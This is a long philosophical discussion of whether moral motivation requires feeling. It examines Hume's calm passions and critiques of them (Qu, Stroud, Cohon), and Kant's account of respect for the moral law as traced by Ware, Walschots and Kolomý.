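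The moral sentiment is the pleasure or uneasiness people feel when they consider a character without reference to their own interest. It fits the finder's honesty better, but it is less clear that it is a passion or that it moves anyone. Wright counts moral feelings among the calm passions and thinks they can, at least in principle, overcome violent ones. Garrett denies that they are passions, but says they give rise to faint forms of love and hatred, which are passions. Merivale discusses Rachel Cohon's argument that moral sentiments do not move people directly. On this argument, they resemble pride and humility, which Hume thinks prompt no action by themselves, and love and hatred, which he thinks lead to action only through a further desire for someone's happiness or misery.

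Even if the moral sentiment does move people, it has the wrong object to be a concern for reasons, because it responds to character rather than to considerations that favour an act. The finder was thinking about whose wallet it was, but this sentiment would have moved her only if she had thought about what keeping it would show about her. Correcting for distance does not help much, because Hume says the correction sometimes changes only what people say. When they blame a crime in ancient history as severely as one next door, he says, they mean that they know it would anger them as much if it were close. A person can believe that without feeling the anger.

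Using the moral sentiment in the argument about autism raises a further problem. At 3.3.1.9 Hume says that sympathy, or empathy in the sense of shared feeling, is the source of people's esteem for justice. A sentimentalist trying to explain how people with impaired empathy can be moral would then be relying on empathy again.

The love of truth, which Hume discusses at 2.3.10, at least concerns the use of reason. But he thinks people enjoy the effort of finding truth rather than truth in itself, and get little pleasure from being told the answer. The truth must also seem important, though mainly to hold their attention. He compares philosophy to hunting. A rich man with no need of the meat will spend hours shooting partridges, but he takes no pleasure in shooting crows, because they aren't fit to eat. A person with this passion might love arguing about what one ought to do with lost property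 and still leave the wallet on the seat, because reading an address on a card takes no ingenuity.

None of the three has reasons as such for its object, so Hume would have to lengthen his list to include a concern for reasons. He could easily allow that, since he offers his instincts as examples and gives a different selection at 2.3.9.8 from the one at 2.3.3.8. A defender could add an instinct to act on reasons, but it would be more in Hume's spirit to explain how people acquire that motive, and he provides most of what the explanation needs. He holds that custom turns repeated acts into inclinations. At 2.3.10.7 he adds that people who pursue an end because they enjoy the pursuit come to care about the end itself, and feel uneasy when they miss it. A child whose parents keep asking "why should you have it?" may begin by giving reasons to get her way, and end up uncomfortable whenever she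 has none to give.

The harder problem is to identify the object of this new passion. To care about reasons as such, a person must be able to think of a fact as counting in favour of an act. Hume could say that a fact counts in favour of an act only when the act serves some passion the person already has. The concern for reasons would then be a concern to satisfy one's other passions effectively, and some other passion would still have to explain why the stranger's ownership mattered to the finder. Or he could say that reason discovers which facts count in favour of which acts. That would give reason a third role, which the argument about motives left out, and the rationalist would have most of what he wanted, with a feeling added to provide the motivation.

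A modern follower of Hume might try to avoid this choice by saying that to see a fact as a reason is already to feel approval of acting on it. Hume does not say this in the *Treatise*, where moral approval is directed mainly at people's characters and motives. A sentimentalist who cites him to show that concern for reasons is a feeling therefore has to argue for a passion that Hume never described.

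## Whether the calm passions are observed or assumed

Hume claims that passions set all our ends and reason only finds the means. Qu (2018), in *Hume's (Ad Hoc?) Appeal to the Calm Passions*, examines this claim using the case of a student who has a test tomorrow and an invitation to a party tonight. She wants to go to the party and feels no desire to revise, but she sees that she ought to revise, so she reluctantly stays home and studies. It seems to her that reason overcame her passion. Hume has to say that a calm passion made her study and that she mistook it for reason.

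She is a harder case for Hume than the finder of the wallet, because nothing tempted the finder. Hume holds in *Of the will and direct passions* that conflict makes the stronger of two passions more violent. If so, resisting the party should have made her supposed desire to revise easier to notice, since she acted on it. Yet she notices only her desire to go to the party. Hume could reply that she did feel the extra agitation but attributed it to missing the party. That is possible, but she would then have made two mistakes about her own feelings, overlooking her desire to revise and misidentifying the source of her agitation.

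A familiar objection to Hume's theory is that people often notice no separate feeling of desire when they act after cool deliberation or do something routine. *Hume's Theory of Motivation*, by Daniel Shaw, sets out this objection while defending a Humean theory. The paper describes a parent who plans the family budget and sets money aside for the children's education. Looking back, the parent would remember thinking about how much to save each month to see them all through university, but not a separate feeling of desire. Hume would attribute the decision to a calm kindness to children.

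Qu quotes two Hume scholars who find Hume's evidence too weak to support his answer. Barry Stroud says that Hume "does not prove, or even make very plausible" the claim that a feeling must be present whenever someone acts. Rachel Cohon calls the appeal to calm passions "inadequate" if Hume meant it as an empirical claim.

Critics object that the calm passion looks ad hoc, meaning that the only reason to believe in it is that it saves a theory from a counterexample. Scientists often save theories by supposing something unseen, and sometimes they are right. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, astronomers supposed that an unknown planet was pulling on it, and in 1846 observers found Neptune close to where the calculations had put it. Astronomers later proposed another planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit, but they never found it. In both cases they needed some evidence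 of the planet besides the irregularity it was supposed to explain. In the student's case, the evidence of a calm passion is that she revised, which is what Hume introduced the passion to explain. Hume says people know calm passions more by their effects than by how they feel, but a rationalist attributes the same effects to reason.

### Defining desire by its role

One could defend Hume's claim as true by definition, in which case it needs no evidence. Stroud suggests that wanting something may just mean being in a state where one acts once one believes that an action will bring it about. This state need not be a separate item in the mind that produces the action. The student revised because she thought it would help her to pass, so on this view she wanted to pass, whatever she felt. Stroud offers this as a departure from Hume, but John Bricke reads something similar into Hume himself, using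 Michael Smith's account of desires as states that the world must fit.

Hume probably did not define passions by their causes and effects. Garrett points out that Hume distinguishes kinds of passion by how they feel, and that Hume thinks words cannot define them. Hume also takes his claims about what causes pride or what anger leads to as discoveries. If passions were defined by their causes and effects, these claims would only be about the meanings of words. Bricke, who gives such an account, admits that it is only "insecurely Hume's".

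Qu argues that the definition would not help Hume even if he had held it, and illustrates this with broken eggs. Suppose a farmer asks what broke the eggs in the henhouse, and a neighbour answers that it was an egg-breaker, meaning by this whatever breaks eggs. The answer is certainly true, and the farmer is no wiser. Suppose that the neighbour means a fox instead. The farmer has now learned something, but nobody could know it just by thinking about the word. Somebody has to look for paw prints, and may find that the farmer trod on the eggs himself. Applied to desire, the argument runs as follows:

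1. If "desire" means only "whatever sets a person's end", then a desire sets the end every time anyone acts. This is trivially true, and it leaves open what sort of thing set the end.
2. If "desire" means something more, such as a state with a certain feel, then Hume's thesis is that one sort of thing causes all motivation. By Hume's own principles, nobody can establish this by definition, since as far as pure reasoning goes "any thing may produce any thing".
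3. So the thesis is either trivial or in need of observation, and if it needs observation, the student is still an apparent exception.

Bricke's treatment of moral beliefs shows how little the bare definition achieves. He argues that if a person's evaluative beliefs can play the main part in explaining what she does, they can't really be beliefs, because whatever plays that part is a desire. The student's judgment that she ought to revise then counts as a desire simply because it kept her at home. A rationalist such as Clarke could accept this use of the word. He would say that the student reached her judgment by reason and that it moved her, so if it is called a desire, reason supplies some desires. He and Hume would then agree that she had a desire but still disagree about what went on in her. Since Hume set out to refute people like Clarke, a definition that Clarke can accept without changing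 his mind doesn't help Hume. Hume also made fun of ancient philosophers who explained whatever puzzled them by a "faculty or an occult quality".

Qu's charge of triviality is slightly too strong for particular cases. If someone says that the student revised because she wanted to pass, we learn that she wasn't doing it to please her mother, and we can expect her to switch to practice papers if she hears they work better. But we don't learn whether reason or a feeling made her want to pass. The dilemma also doesn't apply to Smith's own theory. He aims to explain actions by their goals rather than their causes, and he doesn't claim to be interpreting Hume, so Qu's target is Bricke's use of the theory.

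Qu accepts describing something by its role if there is also a way to check the description against the world. Physicists describe the Higgs boson as the particle that gives elementary particles their mass, and also as a vibration of a certain field. If they found that tiny fairies were weighing the particles down, they would not conclude that Higgs bosons are fairies. To treat desires in the same way, we would have to examine whatever made the student revise and see whether it matched a fuller description of a desire or of a belief. Both sides expect it to have played the same role, so we can't use its role to decide between them. We could only go by how it felt, and Qu concedes that it felt like a belief to the student.

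### Whether people feel calm passions

Stroud, Smith and Shaw all take Hume to mean that people do not feel their calm passions. For Shaw, a calm passion is an unactualised disposition to have a desire, so the parent doing the budget would feel the desire if they stopped to think about the children. If they are right, Hume has a serious problem, because he counts passions among the things the mind perceives and says at 1.4.2.20 of the *Treatise* that we never need to suppose a passion has operated without the person perceiving it.

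Qu thinks it is a misreading of Hume to say that calm passions lack feeling. Hume writes that they produce "little emotion", which implies some. He also says that people confuse them with reasoning because "their sensations are not evidently different", so he must think both have sensations. This fits his account of belief as a lively idea, since liveliness is something people feel. Paxman (2015), in *Imperceptible Impressions and Disorder in the Soul*, likewise denies that calm passions differ from violent ones by lacking feeling, and argues that violent passions are those that disrupt a person's usual ways of thinking.

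Louis Loeb has a different account of calmness, on which a calm passion is one that has become a settled and stable part of someone's psychology. In *Hume on Calm Passions, Moral Sentiments, and the "Common Point of View"*, Chamberlain rejects this as an account of what Hume means by "calm", but agrees that calm passions are less volatile than violent ones. On Loeb's account, we would at least know where to look for evidence. If the student had handed in her homework on time for six years, she would have a settled tendency to put work first. But the tendency might be a steady desire to do well or a steady habit of doing what she judges best, and her school record would look the same in either case.

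On Qu's reading, the student feels something faint and calls it by the wrong name. Hume elsewhere says that people cannot be mistaken about their own impressions, but Qu takes this to rule out only mistakes about how an impression feels, not about what kind of state it is. As a model for such mistakes, Qu borrows James Baillie's comparison with a story from *Don Quixote* that Hume retells in an essay on taste. Two kinsmen of Sancho Panza taste a hogshead of wine, and one detects a hint of leather and the other a hint of iron. The other drinkers laugh at them until someone empties the hogshead and finds an old key on a leather thong. A person with equally fine introspection might detect the calm passion that the student overlooks. But so far nobody has suggested what evidence would settle whether the student has overlooked one, as the key did for the wine.

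More careful questions might help. *Self-Knowledge and Hume's Phenomenology of the Passions* (2021) finds in Hume four ways passions can differ in feel. They can be pleasant or painful, calm or violent, invigorating or softening, and directed towards a specific action or not. So instead of asking the student whether she felt a desire, we could ask whether the thought of the test was slightly unpleasant, or whether deciding to stay in braced her a little. She might say yes to one of these. But the article recommends a sceptical kind of self-knowledge, in which people learn to describe how a passion feels but can't always tell which passion it is. A student who remembers feeling slightly braced may still not know whether what she felt was a desire to pass.

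Hume's own psychology makes the sensation even harder to use as evidence. Garrett notes that Hume claims to have discovered an impression of slight agitation "that secretly attends every idea", and that Hume thinks people also feel something when they infer an effect from its cause. If Hume is right, thinking about the test would have come with a faint feeling even if reason alone had kept the student at home. Both sides should therefore expect a faint feeling, and Hume needs a feeling the student could recognise as a desire.

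Qu accepts that the reports are mixed. Some students in this position would say they had a faint desire to stay in and study, and others would describe the state as a belief. For the sake of argument, Qu grants that a significant proportion would describe it as a belief, and that introspection alone gives Hume's account too little support.

### Overruling the student's report

Qu's main defence of Hume is that a sufficiently good theory can outweigh some contrary observations. It compares two hypotheses, which can be written with M for "sets a person's end", P for "is a passion" and R for "is reason":

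- Hume's hypothesis: for every x, if Mx then Px.
- The rationalist hypothesis: for every x, if Mx then Px or Rx.

Qu judges the two views by three standards that Hume himself used. The rationalist does better on fit with observation, because of cases like the student's. Hume does better on simplicity, since he posits only one kind of thing that sets ends, while the rationalist also needs a special faculty of practical reason. Qu thinks that Hume does better on explanatory power too, because the rationalist leaves this faculty unexplained. There is no fixed rule for weighing these standards, and Qu does not claim that Hume's view is better just because it does better on two of the three.

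Hume also has a rule that the same effect always comes from the same cause. Qu reads this as a rule about the deepest cause. A match and a lightning strike can both start a fire, but in both cases the deepest cause is heat applied to something that burns. The rationalist gives motivation two causes, passion and reason, with no deeper cause in common.

Once Hume has accepted his theory on these grounds, he can reinterpret the exceptions. He did this in ethics when he concluded that virtues are qualities useful or agreeable to their owner or to others, and then moved humility and the other "monkish virtues" to the list of vices, although many people admired them. He defends the practice at 2.3.1.12, while arguing that human actions have causes as regular as those of physical events. He says that one contrary case does not destroy a conclusion based on many others, and that when the evidence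 conflicts we suppose hidden causes are at work. This is reasonable, but a hidden cause of the student's revising need not be a passion.

So Hume was not being arbitrary, which is most of what Qu sets out to show. Qu concludes that these considerations at least weaken the charge that Hume was being ad hoc, even if they do not refute it. Someone who already doubts Hume's generalisation has much less reason to be persuaded.

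Hume's hypothesis implies the rationalist one as Qu writes it. If everything that sets an end is a passion, then everything that sets an end is a passion or reason. The two conflict only if the rationalist adds that reason does sometimes set an end, which a single genuine case would establish. Qu says that Hume faces fewer problem cases than someone who thinks that reason sets every end. This is probably true, but Hume still faces a great many if much calm and routine action is like the parent's budgeting.

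The gain in simplicity is also smaller than it looks. On any account, the student must understand that the test is tomorrow and that an evening's work would help. A rationalist can say, without adding a separate faculty, that the same understanding also lets her see that she ought to revise, and that seeing this sometimes moves her. Qu distinguishes a theory with fewer kinds of things from one with fewer things. Hume has fewer kinds of motive, but if forty students stay in to revise without feeling like it, he has to suppose forty unnoticed passions. Hume himself says that some passions come from an instinct that nobody can account for, and it isn't obvious why an unexplained instinct is more acceptable than an unexplained power of reason.

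The rule about causes has a similar weakness. It applies only if being moved by reason and being moved by passion are the same effect. Qu finds no principled ground for treating them as different effects, because people behave in much the same way in both cases. But Hume says he learned the rule from experience, so if experience seems to include many cases in which reason sets the end, a rationalist can count them as evidence that motivation is an exception to it.

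Hume rejected this sort of defence when other philosophers used it. In his later book on morals, he discusses the theory that all kindness is really self-love. Its supporters could say that a hidden selfish motive is present whenever someone seems generous, and their theory is simpler than Hume's. Hume replies that people plainly appear to have generous motives, and that we must accept this appearance until someone finds a deeper hypothesis that proves otherwise. He attributes the rival theory to a "love of simplicity". By the same standard, we should accept that reason moved the student until someone shows that a passion did. Qu takes Hume's passage to mean that simplicity has to be weighed against the evidence. Qu would add that the student's case is ambiguous, since she may have misclassified what she felt, but a defender of self-love could say the same about a generous person.

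Qu brings in simplicity and the other standards only after Hume's arguments have made a case for his generalisation, and the student then appears as an exception to it. A rationalist will want to count her before generalising. Someone who thinks Hume's argument about motives failed, because it gave no reason to exclude judgments like hers, has no established theory to overrule her with.

On Cohon's interpretation, Hume would not need to assume a hidden passion. According to *Reason, Morality, and Hume's "Active Principles"* (2008), a commentary on her book, she takes Hume to deny that reason alone motivates but to allow that both beliefs and passions do. If so, the student's belief could have kept her at home. This makes Hume easier to defend, but a sentimentalist could no longer cite him to show that every motive includes a feeling.

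### What this means for the wallet

The definition by role gives the finder of the wallet a feeling only in the functional sense, which Clarke would grant.

If Qu reads Hume correctly, Hume also thinks that the finder had a feeling, however faint. Her report is weaker evidence against him than the student's, because the student was attending to her decision while the finder was thinking about dinner. The finder may therefore have felt something, but the reason to think she did comes from Hume's generalisation, and only readers who accept the generalisation have that reason.

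Even this reader could not infer that her motive had valence. A passion may be pleasant or painful, but Hume thinks that people mistake calm passions for reasoning, and he says that reasoning hardly ever brings pleasure or uneasiness. The student's reluctance that evening was unpleasant, but it counted against revising. Nothing in the finder's story was pleasant or unpleasant, as far as she could tell.

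An emotion in the modern sense usually includes a bodily response, the part a calm passion is most likely to lack. Garrett explains that Hume traces the agitation in violent passions to movements of the "animal spirits", a fluid that people then believed ran through the nerves. The calmer the finder's passion was, the less of this movement there would have been. If a physiologist had measured her pulse on the way to the letterbox and found it steady, the result would have been consistent with both Hume's view and Clarke's.

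## Kant's respect for the moral law

Hume held that reason alone never moves anyone to act, so when people seem to act on reason alone, a passion must be moving them. From about 1770, Kant held that people know by reason what is right, and he then had to explain how this knowledge could move them to do it. His eventual answer was respect, a feeling that reason itself produces. Scholars cite Kant by volume and page of the Prussian Academy's edition, so 5:76 means volume 5, page 76.

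### The philosopher's stone

*Kant on Moral Sensibility and Moral Motivation* (Ware 2014) traces the problem through Kant's early writings. In a prize essay of 1762, Kant praised Hutcheson's work on moral feeling and left open whether the first principles of morality come from knowledge or feeling. By 1770 he had decided that moral concepts come from the pure understanding. But in 1773 he wrote to his friend Marcus Herz that the highest ground of morality could not be a mere speculative idea, because "it must have the power to move".

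Suppose a shopkeeper realises he has overcharged a customer and judges that he ought to refund her. According to students' notes from the 1770s, Kant told his classes that a person who makes such a judgment is still very far from acting on it. If the judgment moves him to pay, Kant said, that is moral feeling. He called the secret of giving a judgment this force the philosopher's stone, after the substance alchemists hoped would turn base metals into gold.

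Walschots (2022), in *Achtung in Kant and Smith*, explains why it became so hard for Kant to show how a thought can lead to a feeling. Kant had once accepted that sensing and thinking lie on a continuum and differ only in how distinct they are, which at least makes the step from one to the other short. Around 1769 he came to believe that they are two different faculties, so he then had to explain how they are connected.

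Kant's first solution was to train the feelings separately. Parents and teachers shame a child for lying until she finds lying repulsive, and her repulsion then agrees with the judgment of her understanding. Walschots objects that this gives her understanding little or no role. A child trained well enough would be honest without grasping why lying is wrong.

### Debts to Hutcheson and Adam Smith

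Kant took the idea of moral feeling from the British sentimentalists, above all Hutcheson. Kolomý (2022) explains in *Kant on Moral Feeling and Respect* that Kant read Hutcheson as saying that people recognise a generous act as good by the special pleasure they take in it. Kant kept the feeling but held that it follows the judgment. In *Groundwork for the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), he writes that some people wrongly treat moral feeling as the standard of moral judgment, when it is the effect that the moral law has on the will (4:460).

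Kant's argument for the new order is that a woman can be pleased with herself for telling the truth only if she already thinks she ought to tell it. This is a good argument against anyone who derives duty from the pleasure of having done it. Kant also accused the moral sense theorists of reducing virtue to the pursuit of one's own happiness. That was unfair to Hutcheson, who, as Kolomý notes, had used his theory to argue against this view.

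Kant may owe the idea of respect to Adam Smith, whose *Theory of Moral Sentiments* (1759) appeared in German in 1770. Smith thought that people observe how others judge conduct, form general rules from this, and come to revere those rules. A man in a foul mood stays civil to a friend out of regard for the rules of hospitality. A more violent man may feel that a slight provocation justifies killing his enemy, but his awe of the rule against such revenge restrains him. Even if he breaks the rule, he still feels some of that awe.

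Smith called this regard for rules the sense of duty. Walschots shows that the German translator usually translated "regard" as *Achtung* and "sense of duty" as "feeling of duty", and described this feeling as a *Triebfeder*, the word Kant later used for an incentive. So a German reader would have found in Smith a single state in which people both recognise a rule's authority and are moved to obey it. Kant needed such a state to connect the understanding with the will.

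The evidence for this debt is circumstantial. Scholars are now confident that Kant read Smith's book, probably soon after 1770, but respect for the moral law as an incentive first appears in lecture notes from 1784. If Kant already knew the solution from Smith's book, it is odd that he held a worse one during the 1770s. He also changed a great deal of what he may have borrowed. Smith's rules summarise how impartial spectators tend to feel, while Kant's law comes from reason alone. Smith admired many motives, including generosity, but Kant thought that an act has moral worth only if the person does it from duty.

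### Respect in the *Groundwork*

At 4:398 Kant imagines a kind man whose own grief has extinguished his sympathy for others. He still helps people in distress, "without any inclination", because it is his duty. A second man, cold by temperament, does the same. Kant thinks both show a moral worth that kindness from inclination lacks. He still leaves room for a feeling in what they do. At 4:400 he defines duty as the necessity of an action from respect for the law, and in a footnote on the next page he accepts that respect is a feeling.

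The footnote answers an imagined critic who accuses Kant of hiding behind an obscure feeling. Kant says other feelings come from something affecting us and amount to inclination or fear, but respect is "self-generated by means of a rational concept", in the translation Ware uses. A person feels respect when she recognises a law as binding on her. It resembles fear because the law binds her whether or not it suits her, and it resembles inclination because her own reason lays the law down. For example, a referee who has to award a penalty against his daughter's team may wince at it and also want to be the sort of referee who would award it.

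In this footnote, Kant describes respect both as an effect of the law on a person and as the mere "consciousness of the subjection of my will to a law". The first sounds like a feeling and the second like a thought, and Kant's interpreters still disagree about whether the feeling or the thought moves a person to act.

At 4:460 Kant returns to the philosopher's stone. He says that for beings with senses to will what reason prescribes, reason must be able to produce pleasure in doing one's duty. But he thinks nobody can explain how "a mere thought that contains nothing sensible" could produce pleasure or displeasure. We learn what causes what only from experience, which shows us how one experienced thing leads to another, and we don't experience pure ideas of reason. Ware points out that this also protects Kant from sceptics, because anyone who insists that reason cannot produce a feeling is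 claiming to know more about causes than people can know. But in 1785 Kant still had no explanation of how reason could produce one.

### How the law causes pain

In the *Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), Kant says that human reason cannot explain how a law directly determines the will, and asks instead what must happen in a person's mind when it does (5:72). Ware takes this as a shift from looking at causes from the outside to describing what the person herself must experience.

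Kant had prepared for this in a footnote to the preface (5:9n). There he defines desire as the power to bring things about by means of one's ideas of them, life as the power to act according to the laws of desire, and pleasure as the idea that an object or action agrees with "the subjective conditions of life". Roughly, a thing pleases someone when she represents it as fitting her own powers of wanting and acting. Kant deliberately leaves open whether pleasure always comes before desire or sometimes follows it. If he had defined desire as attraction to an expected pleasure, he would have conceded the argument to Hume from the start. His definition mentions no feeling, so it is close to desire in the functional sense.

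The chapter on incentives (5:71–89) begins by excluding the sentimentalist's order. If someone does the right thing only because of a feeling that had to be there first, the act has "legality, but not morality". The feeling Kant is looking for must therefore come from the law. He derives it roughly as follows:

1. Every inclination rests on feeling.
2. When the moral law determines a person's will, she checks any inclination that conflicts with it.
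3. Checking an inclination has a negative effect on feeling, and this effect is itself a feeling.
4. So the law must produce a feeling in her, which Kant says we may call pain.

The third step is doubtful. A dentist's injection has a negative effect on feeling, but numbness is not a pain. Kant's argument requires the inclination to persist after it is checked, as when a smoker on a long flight still wants a cigarette. It often does persist, but a guest who reaches for the last slice of cake and then hears that the hosts are saving it for a child may stop wanting it.

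Kant next distinguishes two kinds of self-regard. Self-love is a natural fondness for oneself. Reason only limits it to what the moral law allows, and Kant then calls it rational self-love. Self-conceit is satisfaction with oneself, a claim to worth that does not depend on how one behaves. At 5:74 he describes it as self-love passed off as a law. A motorist stuck in a traffic jam shows self-love in wanting to get home. If he drives up the hard shoulder because he thinks his evening matters more than everyone else's, he shows self-conceit, since he treats his own hurry as a reason that binds the other drivers. Once he recognises the moral law, he can still want to get home, but the law entirely "strikes down", in Kant's phrase, his claim to special treatment.

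Ware argues that these are different pains. One is the frustration of not getting what one wants, and the other is humiliation at having thought oneself entitled to it. Drawing partly on Kant's other works, Ware also suggests why self-conceit is so common. Our wants press on us before anything else does, and they continue to do so. Happiness is therefore prominent when we decide what to do, and we mistake its prominence for authority, much as the moon looks bigger near the horizon.

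### From pain to respect

Feeling humiliated is not enough for respect. Kant gives two reasons for thinking that the law also has a positive effect. The first is that weakening an obstacle to an activity furthers that activity (5:79). Just as taking a weight off one pan of a balance makes the other pan sink, humbling self-conceit gives the law more weight in a person's judgment.

The second reason is that a person looks up to whatever humbles her in her own judgment. Because the law comes from her own reason, finding herself bound by it also raises her in her own eyes, and Kant calls this side of the feeling self-approbation (5:81). Ware illustrates it with another of Kant's examples. A man knows he was in the wrong in a quarrel, but vanity and dislike of the other man make him reluctant to admit it. Admitting it humbles him, but also shows him that he can act independently of his vanity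 and dislike.

The argument from obstacles shows only that the law gains influence when self-conceit loses it. This is less than Kant wants, because a change in relative influence needn't feel like anything. The second argument does describe a feeling, but Ware admits that it is hard to remember being humbled or uplifted in this way. He replies that Kant is working out what moral experience must be like for any rational being that can feel, not generalising from people's reports.

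It is also unclear whether respect is pleasant. Kant says that we give way to respect for another person only reluctantly, but also that someone who has put self-conceit aside never tires of contemplating the law. At 5:80 he says that respect "cannot be reckoned either as pleasure or pain". He wants to distinguish it from ordinary feelings, which he thinks we can connect with an idea only through experience. A sentimentalist who wants to show that respect has valence can cite its painful and elevating sides, but has to explain away the passage at 5:80.

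Kant claims that respect is the only feeling we know completely a priori, meaning without relying on experience (5:73). We can't work out in advance whether a child will like oysters, because that depends on how oysters happen to affect her. But Kant thinks we can work out that someone will feel respect if we know only that she has inclinations and recognises the moral law. This conclusion depends on the doubtful third step. It also assumes that reason gives everyone a law that binds them whatever they want, which Clarke could accept but Hume would not.

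Kant also offers some observations. When he meets a humble man more upright than himself, he says, "my mind bows whether I choose it or not", however high he holds his head. He notices that people look for faults in those they respect, to lighten the burden, and that they sometimes do this even to the dead. He also proposes a sort of experiment in which an honest man is tempted to lie for profit and is then reminded of the moral law. The man's reason will abandon the profit at once, he says, as hydrochloric acid abandons lime when a chemist adds an alkali. The remark about looking for faults is shrewd, and many readers will recognise themselves in it. But these cases involve meeting a better person or facing a temptation, and the finder of the wallet did neither.

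### Wills that feel no respect

Kant says at 5:76 that we cannot attribute respect to a supreme being, or to any being without sensibility, the capacity to be affected through sense and feeling. Respect is an effect on feeling, so a being that cannot feel cannot have it. Respect also involves overcoming resistance, and such a being has no inclinations to resist the law.

Kant calls a will holy if by its own nature it always wills what reason recognises as good. He holds that no imperatives apply to such a will (*Groundwork* 4:414). Telling God that he ought to keep his promises would be pointless, because he could not be inclined to break them. In the chapter on incentives, Kant adds that the notion of an incentive applies only to finite beings, since it implies that they need a push to act (5:79), whereas a holy will acts on the law without one.

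Kant's idea of a holy will seriously limits what a sentimentalist can take from him. If a holy will acts on the moral law without feeling, then acting on reason does not in itself require feeling. People need respect because they have inclinations that can pull the other way. The sentimentalist can fairly answer that the autism debate is about human beings, all of whom have inclinations. Whether the argument applies to artificial systems is a separate question, since lacking feelings would not by itself give a machine a holy will.

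Kant denies that people can ever become holy. A creature with needs always has desires it does not fully control, so it can always be tempted. People can forever approach the ideal of obeying the law out of pure love for it, but they can never reach it. Kant scorns those who think they have reached it and do good "like volunteers", as though they needed no command. If the finder thought she was so naturally honest that duty had nothing to do with it, Kant would say she was flattering herself.

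### Moral feeling and the "morally dead"

In *The Metaphysical Elements of Ethics*, an English edition of part of his *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), Kant lists four natural predispositions that make people receptive to duty: moral feeling, conscience, love of one's neighbour and respect for oneself (6:399–403). Kant argues that nobody can have a duty to acquire these predispositions, because someone without them could not be aware of having a duty. People can only have a duty to cultivate the ones they already have.

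Kant defines moral feeling here as the capacity to feel pleasure or displeasure merely from being aware that one's action agrees or conflicts with duty. He says that every human being has some, and that a person with none would be "morally dead" and his humanity would dissolve into mere animality. Kant also says that every choice passes from the idea of a possible action, through a feeling of pleasure or displeasure, to the deed. That feeling may be an ordinary one, which comes before the idea of the law, or a moral one, which can only come after it.

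This is the best support for the affect thesis in these works, because it covers every human choice and mentions valence. But Kant states it as a fact about how people choose, without arguing for it. The remark about moral death is also weaker than it sounds. A few lines later Kant describes moral feeling as the will's susceptibility to being moved by pure practical reason, which makes it trivial that reason can't move anyone without moral feeling. For a substantial claim, a sentimentalist has to use the definition in terms of pleasure and displeasure, and then show that reason could not move a person who felt neither.

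Kant scholars also disagree about whether moral feeling and respect are the same thing, and Kolomý argues that they are. One objection is that respect is for the law in general, while moral feeling responds to a particular action. Kolomý answers that people meet the law only in particular situations, when they ask whether everyone could act on the principle they are about to act on. Another objection is that respect is both painful and elevating, while moral feeling is either pleasure or displeasure, depending on the case. Kolomý attributes this apparent difference to loose wording left over from the British sentimentalists. That is possible, but anyone who accepts this explanation should be cautious about using the same wording to prove that respect is pleasant or unpleasant.

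None of this supports the empathy thesis. The cold man in the *Groundwork* has hardly any sympathy, yet Kant admires his character. For Kant, moral death is the loss of any response to duty, and a person with very little fellow feeling could still be far from it.

### What Kant would say about the wallet

The finder saw that the wallet was someone else's and recognised that she had to return it, whatever she wanted. On Kant's account, this recognition held back any inclination to do otherwise, such as wanting to spend the cash or get home ten minutes sooner, and this was slightly painful. If she had begun to think that her wants entitled her to the money, she stopped thinking so. She felt respect for the moral law and took the wallet to the letterbox.

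But nothing in the story suggests that the finder was tempted. Kolomý thinks the displeasure in respect is probably stronger when people want to do something wrong, so hers would have been faint at most. If no inclination opposed the law, the argument for pain does not apply to her, and there was no obstacle for respect to remove. Kant could reply that self-conceit is a propensity in everyone, so there is always something to humble. That may be true, but she could be as prone to self-conceit as anyone else without that propensity being active while she walked to the owner's house.

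Kant expects virtuous people to be calm. He says virtue requires "moral apathy", which he distinguishes from indifference. A person with moral apathy has feelings, but those that come from the senses do not govern her, because her respect for the law is stronger than all of them together. Kant says the true strength of virtue is "the mind at rest", and he compares excitement about the good to the apparent strength of a patient with a fever. This account describes the finder rather well and resembles Hume's point that a motive can be strong without being violent.

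Hume and Kant judge calm motives differently. Kant uses "passion" for a lasting inclination, such as hatred, and thinks it worse than a burst of anger because its calmness leaves room for a person to adopt evil as a principle. A man who waits ten years to ruin his rival has what Hume calls strength of mind, but Kant thinks he has a true vice.

The finder's report that she noticed no particular feeling would not persuade Kant that she felt none. He thinks people cannot know themselves well enough to be certain of their motives in even a single action. His reason for attributing a feeling to her, like Hume's, therefore comes from his theory. But Kant tried to derive the feeling from what it is to be a rational being with inclinations, whereas Hume's critics say Hume added it to save a generalisation from an awkward case. A rationalist such as Clarke could agree that the finder knew her duty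 by reason and still ask why she must have felt anything when she recognised it. Kant's answer is that the law thwarts inclination, but in her case there was little or no inclination to thwart.

Respect is also narrower than Kennett's reverence for reason, because Kant says that we feel it for something only because of the moral law (5:78). The finder would not need respect to act on a prudential reason. So even if Kant's derivation succeeds, it shows only that a feeling accompanies moral reasons. That would still matter to the autism argument, which concerns what moves people to act morally.

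## Whether the feeling of respect does the motivating

Even if Kant is right that everyone who recognises a duty feels respect, the feeling might be a by-product of whatever moves them to act, as an electric drill's hum is a by-product of the motor that drives it. In that case people would always feel something when they acted from duty, but a sentimentalist could not say that they acted because of the feeling.

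The shopkeeper who overcharged a customer is a better test than the finder of the wallet, who felt no temptation. Suppose the shopkeeper would like to keep the money, sees that he ought to refund her, feels respect for the moral law and refunds her. Kant's readers mostly agree that, on his account, the feeling has to occur, but they disagree about whether it helps motivate the refund.

### Recognition or feeling

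*Sense-Dependent Rationalism* (Tizzard 2017) traces the modern debate to papers by the philosophers Andrews Reath (1989) and Richard McCarty (1993), the second of whom named the two sides. Intellectualists such as Reath hold that recognising the law's authority is enough to move a person, and that the feeling of respect is a side effect. Affectivists such as McCarty agree that recognition comes first, but hold that action also depends on a feeling it produces. Neither thinks the shopkeeper needs a feeling to find out what he ought to do.

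Reath separates two aspects of respect. The practical aspect is the shopkeeper's recognition that the law binds him, which by itself holds his greed in check. The affective aspect is the effect of this check on his feelings. Because human beings have inclinations, the two always occur together, and Reath thinks this is why Kant tends to treat them as one. Henry Allison, another intellectualist, says that the conflict is between principles rather than psychological forces. The shopkeeper can choose between the principle of keeping whatever customers fail to notice and the principle of returning what isn't his without one feeling having to overpower another.

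The intellectualists' best evidence is Kant's remark at 5:76 that respect is not the incentive to morality but "morality itself subjectively considered as an incentive". Reath takes this to mean that moral motivation needs no feeling beyond moral awareness. Allison relies on a passage in *Religion within the Boundaries of Mere Reason* (6:24), where Kant says that an incentive can determine someone's choice only if they have taken it up into their maxim, the rule they act on. If so, a feeling cannot make the shopkeeper act unless he first adopts it as a reason.

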